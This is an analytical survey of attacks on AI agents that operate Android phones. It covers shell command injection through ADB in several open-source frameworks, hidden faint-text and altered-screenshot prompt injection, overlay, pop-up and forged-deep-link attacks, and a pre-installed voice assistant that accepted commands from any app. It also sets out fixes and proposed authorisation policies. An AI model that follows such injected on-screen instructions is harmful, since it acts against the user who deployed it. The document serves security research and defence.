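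This is command injection, a well-known class of flaw that isn't specific to AI. The text comes from the agent's own model, which may have copied it from a screen that an attacker controls. Programmers normally guard against text from strangers, such as entries in a web form, but may trust text from the model. The agent's software then acts as a confused deputy, running the attacker's command with the rights of the person who started the software.

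Other ADB tools for AI agents have had the same problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59834* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes command injection in ADB MCP Server, which lets AI models operate Android devices. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and records a fix. According to CIRCL's *GHSA 54j7 grvr 9xwg*, a copy of the security advisory, one weak point was a field for the phone's ID that accepted any text. An attacker could trick a model into putting a command there, so protecting only the function that types messages would not be enough.

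Outside contributors have also reported the flaw in better-known projects. One, sebastiondev, found that more than 20 ADB calls in the Android part of MetaGPT, a framework for building AI agents, go through a single vulnerable function. Another, JasonOA888, proposed a fix for the typing function in ByteDance's UI-TARS (*fix(security): prevent shell injection in ADB operator*). Both contributors' proposals were still open in June 2026.

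### Four frameworks affected and one not

Zhang and colleagues tested command injection on a Windows PC, using a command that opens the Calculator. The Calculator opened in all 20 trials against each of AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA.

The trials are good evidence that these frameworks build commands unsafely. They are weaker evidence of how often an attacker could get a model to type the necessary text, because the study doesn't specify how the text reached the model in these trials. If it was in the user's request, an agent that types whatever its user asks would have typed it without being tricked.

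The result for Mobile-Agent-v3 is a little puzzling. Zhang and colleagues say elsewhere that this framework chooses an input method for each character. If it also sent each character in a separate ADB command, the PC's shell would never receive the attacker's full text in a single command. Either the framework sends some characters in the same command, or the test used a different function.

Open-AutoGLM was not affected, but the published explanations differ. Zhang and colleagues credit its Base64 encoding, while The Hacker News credits Open-AutoGLM's practice of passing arguments to ADB as a list of separate items rather than as one line for the shell. The code excerpt from Zhang and colleagues shows both, and either would have protected the PC from typed text. Base64 would have done so because none of its characters can start a new command. The list protects more generally because it also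 covers text that the framework doesn't encode.

### Text that models read and people may miss

An attacker who wants the model to type something has to show it the text, preferably without the user noticing. Zhang and colleagues displayed the phrase "This is a line of text" on a nearly transparent overlay and tested whether six models could read it.

| Model | 2% opacity | 5% opacity | 8%, 10% and 20% opacity |
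|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 at each level |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 at each level |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 at each level |
| GLM-4V | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 at each level |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 at each level |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 at each level |

The models missed the phrase only 4 times in 600 trials. Even AutoGLM-Phone, a small model with 9 billion parameters, read it 18 times out of 20 at the lowest opacity.

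It is less certain that people would miss the text. Zhang and colleagues put the limit of human vision at roughly 5 percent opacity, citing a 1968 paper on how well people see striped patterns, but they did not test this with human participants. Text at 2 percent opacity is probably very hard to notice, though that may depend on the screen's brightness and what is behind the text. Text at 20 percent could well be visible.

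All five frameworks also read a short command placed behind the phone's rounded corners, where no user could see it. There was little room for text, since the hidden strip on the Pixel 4 was about 78 pixels wide at the height the researchers chose.

Like the trials with altered screenshots, these tests measured whether a model could read the text, not whether it would obey an instruction.

### The chain against AppAgent

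In one run, Zhang and colleagues combined hidden text, an altered screenshot and command injection. The user had asked AppAgent to send Alice a message on WeChat. A malicious app on the phone first displayed faint text with an instruction to wait before taking the next screenshot. The app then altered a saved screenshot so that it seemed to show an instruction to change the message. The model accepted this instruction, AppAgent built a command from the replacement text, and a new file appeared on the PC. The researchers intended the file to contain the name of the PC's current folder, as harmless proof that their command had run.

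The proof may be flawed because its test command was written for a Unix-style shell, as found on Linux and macOS, but the study's laptop ran Windows 11. The standard Windows shell would not have split that text into two commands. It would probably have sent most of the text to the phone, run the folder command there, and saved the output on the PC. If the researchers used that laptop and shell, the test shows that text from the phone could create a file on the PC, but not that it could run any command there. The Calculator trials are better evidence for that.

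A real attacker could use the flaw to download and run other software on the PC. That software would have the same access as the person who started the agent, which may include documents, saved passwords and the model's API key. It could also send ADB commands back to the phone. Through these commands, the malicious app could install or operate other apps, which Android's sandbox had prevented it from doing directly.

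The Hacker News points out that Wu and colleagues had already used instructions on overlays against AppAgent and Mobile-Agent in 2025. Zhang and colleagues extended the attack from the phone to the controlling PC.

### Which permissions the chain needs

Zhang and colleagues describe the required permissions inconsistently. The abstract says a malicious app can run commands "even without any privilege permissions", the introduction says the chain needs only storage access, and the case study lists both storage access and permission to draw over other apps. The case study best matches what they did, since the faint notice needed an overlay and the altered screenshot needed storage access.

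The other descriptions make more sense as variants:

| How the text reaches the model | Permission | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faint notice and altered screenshot | Drawing over other apps, and storage | One complete run against AppAgent |
| Altered screenshot only | Storage | Altering the file worked 19 times in 20 against AppAgent, but without the later steps |
| Faint text only | Drawing over other apps | Models could read the text; no complete run |
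| Text in the malicious app's own window | None | Not tested |
| Hidden text in a picture sent through a messaging app | None, and no malicious app | Proposed as an extension; not tested |

Storage access alone is probably enough, since the app could usually alter a screenshot in time without the faint notice. The only attack in the study that worked without permissions was intercepting broadcasts, which reveals typed text but doesn't run commands.

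The case study calls storage and overlay access "standard Android permissions", but they are harder to get than that phrase suggests because the user has to turn on each one in Android's settings.

The picture variant would be the most worrying if it worked, because the attacker would only have to send someone a message. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the text in small changes of colour, but messaging apps often compress pictures, which could destroy those changes before the picture reaches the agent.

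### Taking the shell out of the command

The fix is for the framework to start the ADB program directly and pass it the command as a list, with the model's text as one item. No shell on the PC then interprets the text, so its punctuation can't start a new command there. Python, the language of the affected code, has built-in support for this. In MetaGPT, all the calls go through one function, so most of the changes would be made there.

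Removing dangerous characters is a much weaker fix. The Hacker News found that AppAgent's current code removes spaces and single quotation marks but leaves several other characters that shells treat as instructions. A filter like this also damages ordinary messages by turning "don't" into "dont".

Passing a list only partly solves the problem, because ADB's shell command joins the items together again and gives them to a second shell, on the phone. Punctuation in the model's text can still have a special meaning there. An attacker might be unable to run commands on the PC but still able to run them on the phone with ADB's authority, which is far greater than an ordinary app's. Developers should also quote or encode the text for the phone's shell, as Open-AutoGLM does with Base64, though perhaps not as a deliberate defence. Zhang and colleagues tested injection only on the PC, and they don't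 mention the phone's shell in their proposed fix.

Neither measure stops the attacker from manipulating the agent. Even with the fix in place, AppAgent would still have read the altered screenshot and typed the attacker's text into the chat with Alice. An ordinary sentence asking for money would contain nothing for a shell to misinterpret.

A confirmation prompt helps only if the attacker can't influence when it appears. Zhang and colleagues recommend triggering it based on the action itself, such as sending a message, because a model that has read a false screenshot may consider the action routine. Developers also need to protect the screenshots. MobA streams them safely but builds commands unsafely, while Open-AutoGLM builds commands safely but doesn't protect its screenshots.

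### Disclosure and the projects' response

Zhang and colleagues first contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba. They found that the companies' security teams didn't usually handle open-source research projects, and that the projects had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The team then sent detailed reports to the projects' public contacts and to outside reporting services, and gave the maintainers 90 days "where feasible". They published the paper on 1 July 2026 and a revision on 14 July.

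By 17 July, the maintainers had not replied and the unsafe shell call was still in the public code, according to The Hacker News. None of the five projects had published a security policy, and none of the flaws had a CVE number, the standard identifier that helps users and security tools track a vulnerability. The site contrasts this with Microsoft's handling of Semantic Kernel, an agent framework in which model output could also reach a shell. Microsoft published two CVEs and released a fixed version.

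There is little sign of repairs since then. Trendshift's *TencentQQGYLab/AppAgent*, a page that tracks activity on the project, shows no merged pull requests (accepted code contributions) between 27 September and 26 November 2026. This count would miss any changes the maintainers made directly to the code, but the project looks largely inactive. It still gained 43 stars in that period, so new people are finding it.

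In June, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* dated Open-AutoGLM's last code update to 6 March 2026. It is unclear whether its maintainers or those of the other three frameworks have fixed their code since The Hacker News checked. Anyone who still uses AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 or MobA should probably check the code for the shell call first, or run the framework on a computer that holds nothing important.

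### The case for controlling a phone through ADB alone

An agent can do some tasks in fewer steps with ADB than through the screen. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an agent that used the screen took seven steps to find and delete a video, while one that used ADB listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again.

The researchers gave three general coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, a text-only connection to Android. The agents saw no screenshots or accessibility trees and had no special training for phones. The table compares the best of these agents with the best screen-based agent that the researchers ran themselves.

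| Test | Claude Code with Opus 4.7, ADB only | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, screen-based |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, 116 tasks | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| MobileWorld, 117 tasks | 51.9% | 43.2% |
| 45 tasks chosen to suit ADB | 68.9% | 33.3% |

The comparison favours ADB in two ways. Gu and colleagues designed the 45 tasks around work that is awkward to do by tapping, such as combining information from several apps. The ADB agents also used large commercial models, while the screen-based agents used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so some of the difference probably comes from the models.

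Screen-based agents have also improved. Google's open-source ARTEMIS, which combines the structured description of the screen with text recognition and image analysis, completes more than 99 percent of AndroidWorld's tasks, according to IlSoftware.it's *Google ARTEMIS open source*. ADB alone can't match that result, because Gu and colleagues could find command-line solutions for only 103 of the 116 tasks. The other 13 needed steps such as taking a photo or reading a receipt. In the 45 tasks chosen to suit ADB, the ADB agents' average lead ranged from about 30 percentage points when they had to make the same change to many items to about 52 when they had to total or rank many records. It was about 41 points when they had to find the records that met several conditions.

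Gu and colleagues didn't test any attacks, but the design rules some out. The agent takes no screenshots, so it can't read faint text on an overlay or receive an altered image. It never taps, so its taps can't be redirected, and it wouldn't type a password into a fake login screen.

But it still reads text that other people wrote, including messages, calendar entries and file names, any of which could contain an indirect prompt injection. The consequences could also be worse. An attacker has to exploit a programming error to make a screen-based agent run a command on the PC, whereas these coding agents routinely write shell commands. Passing arguments as a list wouldn't help, because the agent is designed to run the model's commands.

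Ordinary mistakes also matter more with ADB, because one command can delete a whole folder and a user watching the phone may see nothing happen. On AndroidWorld tasks that ADB could solve, 87 percent of the ADB agents' failed attempts involved departing from the instructions, compared with 73 percent for the screen-based agents. Failing to check the result properly was also more common among the ADB agents.

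More coding agents may soon control phones. Legouge (2026) reports in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu* that ARTEMIS lets Claude, Codex and OpenClaw operate a real Android phone. Developers could reduce the risk by giving such agents a few narrow tools, such as ones that search one folder or read one calendar, instead of general command-line access.

Gu and colleagues tried something similar by adding four tools for working with files and databases. GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate rose by 11.8 and 14.3 percentage points in two agents, partly because the tools handled punctuation that the model often got wrong in shell commands. The other models' results changed by at most 1.4 points. But all the agents kept the general command line, so the experiment doesn't show how many tasks they could complete without it.

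## Built-in assistants that accept or send unverified requests

A phone maker's own assistant can capture the screen and create touches through Android itself, so it doesn't need to use ADB, save screenshots where other apps can change them, or build commands for a PC's shell. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such assistants, but other researchers have examined several. Their results suggest that system privileges close some channels to attack but don't ensure that the assistant is dealing with the right app. Some assistants open an impostor instead of the intended map or messaging app, and at least one accepted instructions from any app on the phone.

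### Nine agents and eleven attacks

Wu and colleagues published what seems to be the first broad comparison in May 2025. Their testing tool, AgentScan, runs on a PC. For each kind of attack, it installs a malicious app on the phone, gives the agent an ordinary task and records what happens. They tested five frameworks that all used GPT-4o (AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT, AppAgent and two versions of Mobile-Agent) and four commercial agents, which they call Agents A to D.

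On average, 6.3 of the 11 attacks worked against each agent. Eight worked against AppAgent, the most of any agent, and four worked against Agent A, the fewest. The table shows how many times each attack succeeded in ten trials, each with a different task. Agent D has two columns because it can read the screen in two ways.

| Attack | Five frameworks | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D, using screenshots | Agent D, using the structured description |
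|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 5 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd character strings in the request | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake button on an overlay | 4 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fake app icon | 10 for three; not applicable to two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlay that changes the structured description | 9 or 10 for three; 0 for two | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
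| Instructions in on-screen text | 2 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Transparent overlay | 10 for all | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pop-up just before a tap | 10 for all | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Forged package name | Failed against three; not applicable to two | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Forged deep link | Failed against three; not applicable to two | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
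| Private data in the system log | Not found | Found | Found | Not found | Found | Found |

Transparent overlays and pop-ups succeeded in all 100 trials against the frameworks. The pop-up appeared a few milliseconds before the tap, so the attack resembles action rebinding with a notification in place of a second app. In the detailed results, each attack worked against seven of the nine agents, and Agent A resisted both, although Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that every agent failed against both.

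Agents A, B and C never followed instructions in on-screen text, probably because hand-written scripts choose most of their steps. The scripts also made the agents easy to disrupt because they look for particular elements in the structured description of the screen. An overlay that added its own elements stopped all three agents every time, though this usually interrupts the task without giving the attacker control. Agent D shows the same trade-off. When it worked from screenshots, it followed planted instructions in eight out of ten trials, and the changed description disrupted only two. When it worked from the structured description, it never followed planted instructions, but the changed description disrupted nine trials.

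Other apps could attack the commercial agents in about as many ways as they could attack the frameworks, with averages of 5.25 and 5.2 successful attacks. Two further attacks, a harmful request and an odd string of characters, come from the user. Including them raises the frameworks' average to 7.2 but leaves the commercial agents' at 5.25, because the commercial agents were better at refusing bad requests.

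An attack on AppAgent reset the test phone to its factory settings. Mobile-Agent-v2 typed a bank card password into a screen that belonged to the attacker, although this run combined three attacks and assumed that the agent had already stored the password in its memory.

Wu and colleagues then changed Mobile-Agent-v2 so that it checked the screen again before acting and tied each action more closely to an on-screen element. Attacks using overlays and pop-ups fell from ten successes to none, and those using instructions in on-screen text fell from ten to two. The researchers don't report how many ordinary tasks the modified agent could still complete. They also couldn't make similar changes to the commercial agents, whose worst weaknesses were elsewhere.

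### Which of the four were built in

Agents A and B, the two that create touches at the operating-system level, almost certainly came with the phone. Agents C and D rely on accessibility services, as a downloaded agent would.

Wu and colleagues describe the four agents as a mixture of phone makers' assistants and downloadable apps, but call all four "system-level" when they discuss the results. They also specifically call Agent C a system agent. It could be one, since phone makers can use accessibility services too. Two phone makers acknowledged the team's reports, which is consistent with two of the agents being built in but doesn't prove that only two were.

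If A and B were the built-in agents, an average of 4.5 attacks worked against them, compared with six against C and D. With two agents in each group, that difference could easily come from the particular products. A more informative difference is that A and B resisted transparent overlays, while C and D failed every time. System-level touches alone don't explain this, since the frameworks' ADB taps also landed on the overlays. Wu and colleagues offer no explanation.

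Forged deep links and package names worked against all four, whatever their privileges.

### A navigation link that carries two addresses

When a user asks an assistant for directions from the office to their home, the assistant could open Amap, a Chinese navigation app, and type both addresses. Putting them in a deep link is quicker. Android passes the link to an app that has registered for links of that kind.

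Wu and colleagues' malicious app had registered for the same kind of link as Amap. Android opened the malicious app, which received the route's start and destination. An app normally needs the user's permission to learn their location, but it needs none to register for a link. A second test, with the delivery app Meituan, exposed what the user was searching for. An attacker could also pass the link on to the genuine app afterwards, so the user would still get their directions and notice very little.

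Android can't prevent this by checking ownership, because Amap's developers made up the prefix that its link begins with. Christan explains that any app can register for such a prefix and Android can't determine who owns it. Android can check ownership of links that begin with "https", because a developer can prove control of the website's domain. Beyond navigation, Christan found 18 registrations for unverifiable links in Google's own apps. Some of those links carry payment data, eSIM activation codes or the secret keys used for two-factor login.

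In the AgentScan result, Wu and colleagues report that the attack worked but not how many times they tried it. When two apps can open the same link, Android normally prompts the user to choose one. They don't explain whether the agents saw this prompt or how the agents responded. An assistant that taps the first option, or the one with the right icon, would be easy to mislead.

The frameworks avoided the attack because they open apps by tapping icons and never send a link. They were vulnerable to fake icons instead. Three of them opened the impostor app in all ten trials, while the commercial agents never opened it.

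An assistant's developers can fix most of this problem by naming the package that should receive the link, so that Android delivers it to that app or to none. This requires one extra setting in the request, much like addressing a broadcast to a single keyboard.

### Forged package names and exposed logs

Naming a package helps only if the app with that name is genuine. In the package-name attack, Wu and colleagues built imitations of WeChat, Google Maps and the phone's clock with the same package names as the originals. All four commercial agents opened the imitations.

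But the team had first replaced the genuine apps. Android doesn't let two installed apps share a package name, and it accepts an update only if it is signed with the original app's certificate, so a malicious app can't take WeChat's package name on a phone that already has WeChat. The attacker in the study is assumed to control one ordinary app, which can't silently remove another, and even the user normally can't uninstall a pre-installed clock. Action rebinding did make agents uninstall an app, so an attacker might combine the two attacks, but neither team tested this.

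The attack is more plausible on a phone that never had the genuine app. A user might install a fake Google Maps from a website, and an assistant would later open it because the name matches. This resembles ordinary app fraud more than a flaw that exposes every user of the assistant.

A built-in assistant could detect these imitations by checking the app's signing certificate. If it supports a fixed list of apps, it could store the expected certificate for each one and refuse to open anything else. This would also detect an app that copies only the icon and the displayed name.

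The third weakness that Wu and colleagues found only in commercial agents was log leakage. Agent A wrote the screen state and its tap positions to Android's system log, Agent D wrote several rounds of the user's instructions there, and Agent B leaked data too. The team read the logs over ADB, as could a program on a computer that the user has approved for debugging, but an ordinary app on an unrooted phone generally can't read other apps' logs. Leaving such detailed logging in a finished product is careless, but of the three weaknesses only deep-link forgery clearly gives an ordinary app something it shouldn't have.

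### A voice assistant that trusted the caller's description of itself

Naming the right app or using a verified link protects the sender of a request, but not the app that receives it. Google Wallet uses verified links, but Christan found that any app can still open some of Wallet's sensitive screens by addressing them directly. This is documented Android behavior, so Wallet would have to check the caller itself.

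A built-in assistant that accepts requests from other software has the same responsibility, and much more depends on it. In *Beyond Sensitive APIs*, Deng, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an AI voice assistant, from a maker they don't name, that comes pre-installed on hundreds of millions of phones. Any app on the phone could reach the assistant's content provider, a component through which an Android app shares data with other apps or accepts commands from them.

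The assistant made two checks before it accepted an instruction. The first looked for a label marking the request as coming from a linked device, but the calling app wrote that label itself. The second took the caller's true package name from Android and accepted the caller if that name was on an approved list or matched a name in the request. The calling app also wrote the name in the request, so it could pass by entering its own.

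After passing these checks, the instruction went to the part of the assistant that handles spoken requests. Deng and colleagues write that an attacker could then use functions that include controlling a car remotely, controlling smart-home devices and sending personal messages. They demonstrated that an outside instruction gets through, and the vendor acknowledged the flaw. They don't describe trying each of these functions, or say whether the assistant would ask the user to confirm a message before sending it.

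This is a very direct form of privilege escalation. A torch app with no permission to send messages requests one through the assistant, which sends it with its own authority, acting as a confused deputy. The attacker doesn't need an overlay, an accessibility service or any permission that the user has to approve, and doesn't need to deceive the model. In an indirect prompt injection, a well-trained model may detect that an instruction came from a web page and ignore it. Here the instruction arrives through the same route as the user's own, so the model has no reason to treat it as suspicious.

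A second vendor's phones leaked information in the opposite direction. A pre-installed data-collection service stored full voice-assistant queries in plain text, along with precise locations and photo file paths, and gave them to any app that claimed the right package name.

### 819 paths, most of them unrelated to assistants

Deng and colleagues found both flaws with CALLIX, a tool that looks for weak access checks in pre-installed apps. It starts from each content provider that other apps can reach, traces the code to operations that read or change sensitive data, and collects the checks along the way. It then uses a language model to judge whether each check establishes who is calling or relies on information the caller can fake.

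CALLIX analyzed five software images from each of ten phone vendors, including Google, Samsung and Xiaomi. The images contained 1,750 distinct pre-installed apps with reachable content providers. The tool reported 819 vulnerable code paths across 197 apps and all ten vendors.

The researchers checked a random sample of 492 paths by hand and confirmed 468 of them, each with a working demonstration, for a precision of 95.1 percent. If that rate holds for the rest, about 780 of the 819 paths are real. In a separate test on 500 paths, CALLIX missed 20 of the 250 that were vulnerable. It examines only content providers, so its results wouldn't include a voice assistant that accepts unchecked requests through another component.

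Most of the 819 paths are unrelated to AI agents. Deng and colleagues class only 20 of them, in five apps, under on-device AI and assistants. A few more probably belong there, because other categories include agents' command channels and assistants' diagnostic logs. The largest category contains 118 paths that expose photos and videos. Many other paths expose text messages, files or the layout of the home screen.

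The study is still useful evidence about built-in assistants because it shows how often phone makers get this kind of check wrong. Of 10,950 access checks that CALLIX recovered, 2,347 relied on information that doesn't establish the caller's authority, most often a package name. About 92 percent of the vulnerable paths were in software outside Android's shared open-source apps. Assistants written by phone makers are in that category, and they have wide permissions. Users usually can't remove them while waiting for an update.

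Vendors had confirmed 278 of the 468 reported flaws when the paper appeared. They had paid rewards for some and fixed or scheduled fixes for others, and the rest were still under review. Because the paper doesn't identify the voice assistant, its users can't tell whether their phones are affected or already fixed.

Running CALLIX cost an average of 12 US cents in model fees per content provider, or roughly $330 for the whole collection. A phone maker could easily afford to run something similar before each release, and an attacker could afford it too.

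The fix is well understood. Android attaches the caller's user ID to every request of this kind, and the receiving app can compare it with a list of trusted callers, check the caller's signing certificate, or require a signature permission. Christan found Google components that correctly reject unauthorised callers. The voice assistant's developers evidently intended to restrict access but checked the wrong information.

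### The permission behind the Doubao phone

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, took a less common route to system privileges. It doesn't make phones, and according to China Daily (2025), it has no plans to start. In December 2025, the phone maker ZTE released an engineering prototype, the Nubia M153, with an assistant based on ByteDance's Doubao model. Users could ask the assistant to order takeaway food, compare prices across shopping apps or answer a WeChat message.

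The phone gives the assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a signature permission that apps need to forge touches and that ordinary apps can't get. In Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, industry experts said phone makers usually reserve this permission for their own system components. One of them said the assistant was in effect part of the operating system and no longer third-party software.

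According to *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the part of the assistant that operates apps also has permission to read the contents of the screen directly, close or rearrange running apps, and run apps on a virtual display that the user doesn't see. The researchers call this "God Mode" and point out that anyone who compromised the assistant would control practically the whole phone.

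These permissions let the assistant avoid the weaker channels, but the researchers found that considerable risk remains. When they asked it to open WeChat and Gmail, it opened fake versions of both. When asked to check a recent email, it tapped a link in a phishing message. The link didn't open properly, so the assistant copied the address into a browser. It also forwarded a message containing a verification code to another contact, because the user had asked it to forward the latest message.

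In one test, a malicious app with overlay permission and an accessibility service waited until the assistant opened Gmail on the virtual display, then showed a slow-network notice with a Refresh button on that display only. The assistant tapped the button. Someone looking at the phone would have seen nothing unusual. An app with those two permissions is dangerous anyway, so using the assistant mainly made the attack invisible to the user. It isn't clear whether ComputerControl, Android's own framework for running agents on a virtual display, would block such an overlay.

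Zou and colleagues describe individual cases without giving the number of attempts, so the tests can't show how often the assistant makes these mistakes. They also report a success rate for attacks on a standard set of risky tasks, but give it as about 40 percent in the abstract and over 50 percent in the introduction.

The assistant had some working safeguards. It refused to delete emails or transfer money, and it couldn't see pages that an app had marked as protected from screenshots, even though one of its permissions covers protected content. Either ByteDance chose not to use that permission or the permission didn't work as its name suggests.

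### Why apps turned the assistant away

Within days of the launch, the assistant's users had trouble with some of China's biggest apps. WeChat crashed, blocked logins or temporarily restricted accounts, according to users' posts reported by Tech Edition (2025). Lawfare reports that the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay also blocked the phone, and that WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) also lists the ticket seller Damai and the second-hand market Idle Fish among the affected apps. Some banking apps restricted the phone too.

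WeChat's explanation is plausible, because malware such as SharkBot also simulates touches and an agent has no standard way to identify itself. Zou and colleagues write that an app that can't tell an agent from malware has to either weaken its defences or block the agent. ZTE had given the assistant permission to operate WeChat, but WeChat couldn't verify this from the assistant's taps.

Security probably wasn't the only motive. Zou and colleagues argue that companies such as Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, lose advertising and recommendations when an agent uses their apps on someone's behalf. A ticket seller also has reasons to keep out automated buyers, whoever sends them. None of the reports makes it possible to separate these motives.

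ByteDance backed down on the most disputed uses of its assistant. It removed the assistant's ability to control WeChat and said it was working with developers on a solution. It also restricted the assistant in finance apps, apps that pay rewards for activity and some competitive games, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) and China Daily. It continued to pursue the approach, and told reporters that it was discussing the assistant with several other phone makers.

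The restrictions limit what an attacker could gain, since an attacker can't trick an assistant into paying from an app it can't open. They also prevent the assistant from doing many of the tasks that people would most like to hand over. A more lasting arrangement would let an app recognise the assistant and decide which actions to accept from it. Google has tried to build roughly this with AppFunctions.

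## AppFunctions: verified callers, content of unknown origin

With AppFunctions, an app's developers choose what agents can do in the app, and Android controls which agents can make requests. An agent no longer has to imitate a person tapping the screen. But Android verifies only which app is calling, not where the text in the call came from, so an agent can still send a message that an advertiser wrote.

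### From a declared function to a call

If the developers of a messaging app want agents to send messages through it, they write a function with a description and a list of the details it needs, such as the recipient and the message text. According to Android Developers, Google's software library generates an XML file that lists the app's functions, and Android uses this file to index them. When a user makes a request, the agent looks through the indexed descriptions, picks a function and fills in the details.

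The agent gives the call to Android, which starts the messaging app if necessary and passes the call on. According to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*, the app's developers must protect the receiving service with the BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE permission. As with accessibility services, only Android itself can then connect to the service.

The agent also needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of Android's source code, only privileged system apps currently receive it, so a malicious app can't trick the user into granting it.

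In May 2026, Google was still testing the connection with Gemini privately and let only a limited number of apps and system agents use the whole process. TecnoAndroid's *Android ha già una gabbia per gli agenti AI, ma è vuota* describes the permission as practically reserved for Google's own software and says almost no developers have built functions yet. One working example is Samsung's Gallery app, which Gemini can use on the Galaxy S26 (Android Developers Blog, 2026).

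An app doesn't need the permission to call its own functions. *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a small agent added to a bike-sharing app this way. The agent runs on the phone with Google's Gemini Nano model and uses the app's three functions, which list bike networks, list stations and find nearby stations.

In its documentation, Google tells developers to test functions with ADB commands that list them, inspect their descriptions and run them. A program on a computer that the user has approved for debugging could presumably use the same commands, so AppFunctions doesn't remove the danger of leaving debugging on.

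### The receiving app no longer learns who called

In Android 16, the receiving app gets the caller's package name and signing information. From Android 17, the name is always empty and the signing information is always unknown. Google had already advised developers to make their functions behave the same way for every caller.

This gives the developers of an app like WeChat less control than they might want. They could offer a function for reading messages and leave out one for payments, but they couldn't accept payment requests from Gemini and refuse them from another authorised assistant, because both calls would look the same. They would have to trust Google and the phone maker to choose the assistants well.

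With AppFunctions, Android checks the caller before the call arrives, so each developer doesn't have to get that check right. The pre-installed voice assistant that Deng and colleagues examined accepted commands from any app because its developers had checked a name that the caller could set itself.

### Attacks that a named function prevents

An AppFunctions call specifies an app and a function, so the agent doesn't need to guess screen coordinates. If a malicious app opens another app while the model is generating its response, the call still goes to the specified app. A transparent overlay can't intercept the call either, because the agent doesn't tap the screen.

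AppFunctions calls are also much harder to intercept. Android delivers each call to one app instead of broadcasting its text, so an app that listens for AdbKeyboard's broadcasts would receive nothing. The agent doesn't type into a text field, so a malicious accessibility service gets no text-change events. The service could still read the message when the messaging app displays it.

These benefits apply fully only if the agent also gets its information through functions. If it reads the screen first, faint text or hidden instructions in the accessibility tree can still mislead it, and it may then call the right function with the wrong details.

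Impostor apps could also remain a problem, because a malicious app's developers can declare functions and write the descriptions that agents read. A fake map app might advertise a directions function and receive the user's addresses, much as Wu and colleagues' app did with a forged deep link. Checking the app's signing certificate would help here too.

### Two messages from the same caller

Suppose the user dictates a message to John: "The meeting is at the Harbour Café." The agent calls the messaging app's function with John's name and that sentence. The next day, the user asks the agent to find the venue on the organiser's web page and send it to John. An advertisement on the page contains a sentence with a different venue, and the agent copies that sentence into the message.

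Android handles the two calls the same way because both come from the same authorised agent, use the same function and have the same recipient. Nothing in the second call shows that the text came from an advertisement. The agent has become a confused deputy, and the advertiser didn't need an app on the phone.

Android couldn't solve this by rejecting all text that the user didn't supply, because users sometimes want the agent to copy something another person wrote. One of Google's examples for AppFunctions is a request to take a noodle recipe from Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list.

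In *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (October 2026), Ahn and Lee estimated how common such requests are in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Of 81 sensitive details in the benchmark's correct solutions, such as recipients and payment amounts, 44 appeared in material the agent could read but not in the user's request. With a narrower definition, the count was 25 of 57. One task, for example, asks the agent to invite "the same participants" as an earlier meeting, so it has to get their names from the calendar. These counts come from text matches in a single benchmark, so they give only a rough idea of what phone users ask for.

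The same agents may soon receive more outside material. Gemini can already work with services such as Dropbox and OpenTable, and in October Li (2026) reported in *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search* that Google had announced a platform for adding others.

### Source and authorisation as separate conditions

Ahn and Lee propose that a system should allow an action *a* only if it meets two conditions:

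Allow(*a*) = SourceEligible(*a*) and TaskAuthorized(*a*)

An action meets the source condition if its data came from a source the policy permits, such as an approved website. It meets the authorisation condition if the user approved that operation with that content and recipient.

In the venue example, suppose the organiser's site is on the approved list and the advertiser's is not. The user wants to send one paragraph to John.

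| What the agent tries to send | Eligible source? | Authorised by the user? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser's paragraph, to John | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The advertisement's paragraph, to John, after the user approved it by mistake | No | Yes | Blocked |
| The organiser's paragraph, to Alice | Yes | No | Blocked |

The mistake in the middle row is easy to make if the advertisement looks like part of the page. A confirmation box would show a plausible sentence and the right recipient. The source condition helps only if the list of approved sources already exists. If the list grew whenever the user approved a message, it would now include the advertiser.

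An eligible source can still contain false or malicious text. If the organiser's site let visitors post comments, a comment giving the wrong venue would meet the source condition because it would come from the same site as the genuine announcement.

### The missing web origin

A phone can apply the source condition only if it can identify the source. Browsers distinguish sites by origin, usually the protocol, host name and port number. Many Android apps display web pages through a component called WebView. Ahn and Lee checked whether an agent that reads such a page through the accessibility tree can determine the page's origin.

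They embedded one web page in another and served the two from different origins. Scripts inside the browser reported both origins correctly. The accessibility fields gave the name of the app displaying the page and details such as each element's position and role, but no field gave the origin of either page. The only web addresses in the records came from the app's address bar.

The fields marked where the embedded page began, so a cautious agent could ignore everything inside it. But they didn't include the page's origin, so an agent couldn't use the origin to accept an embedded map and reject an embedded advertisement.

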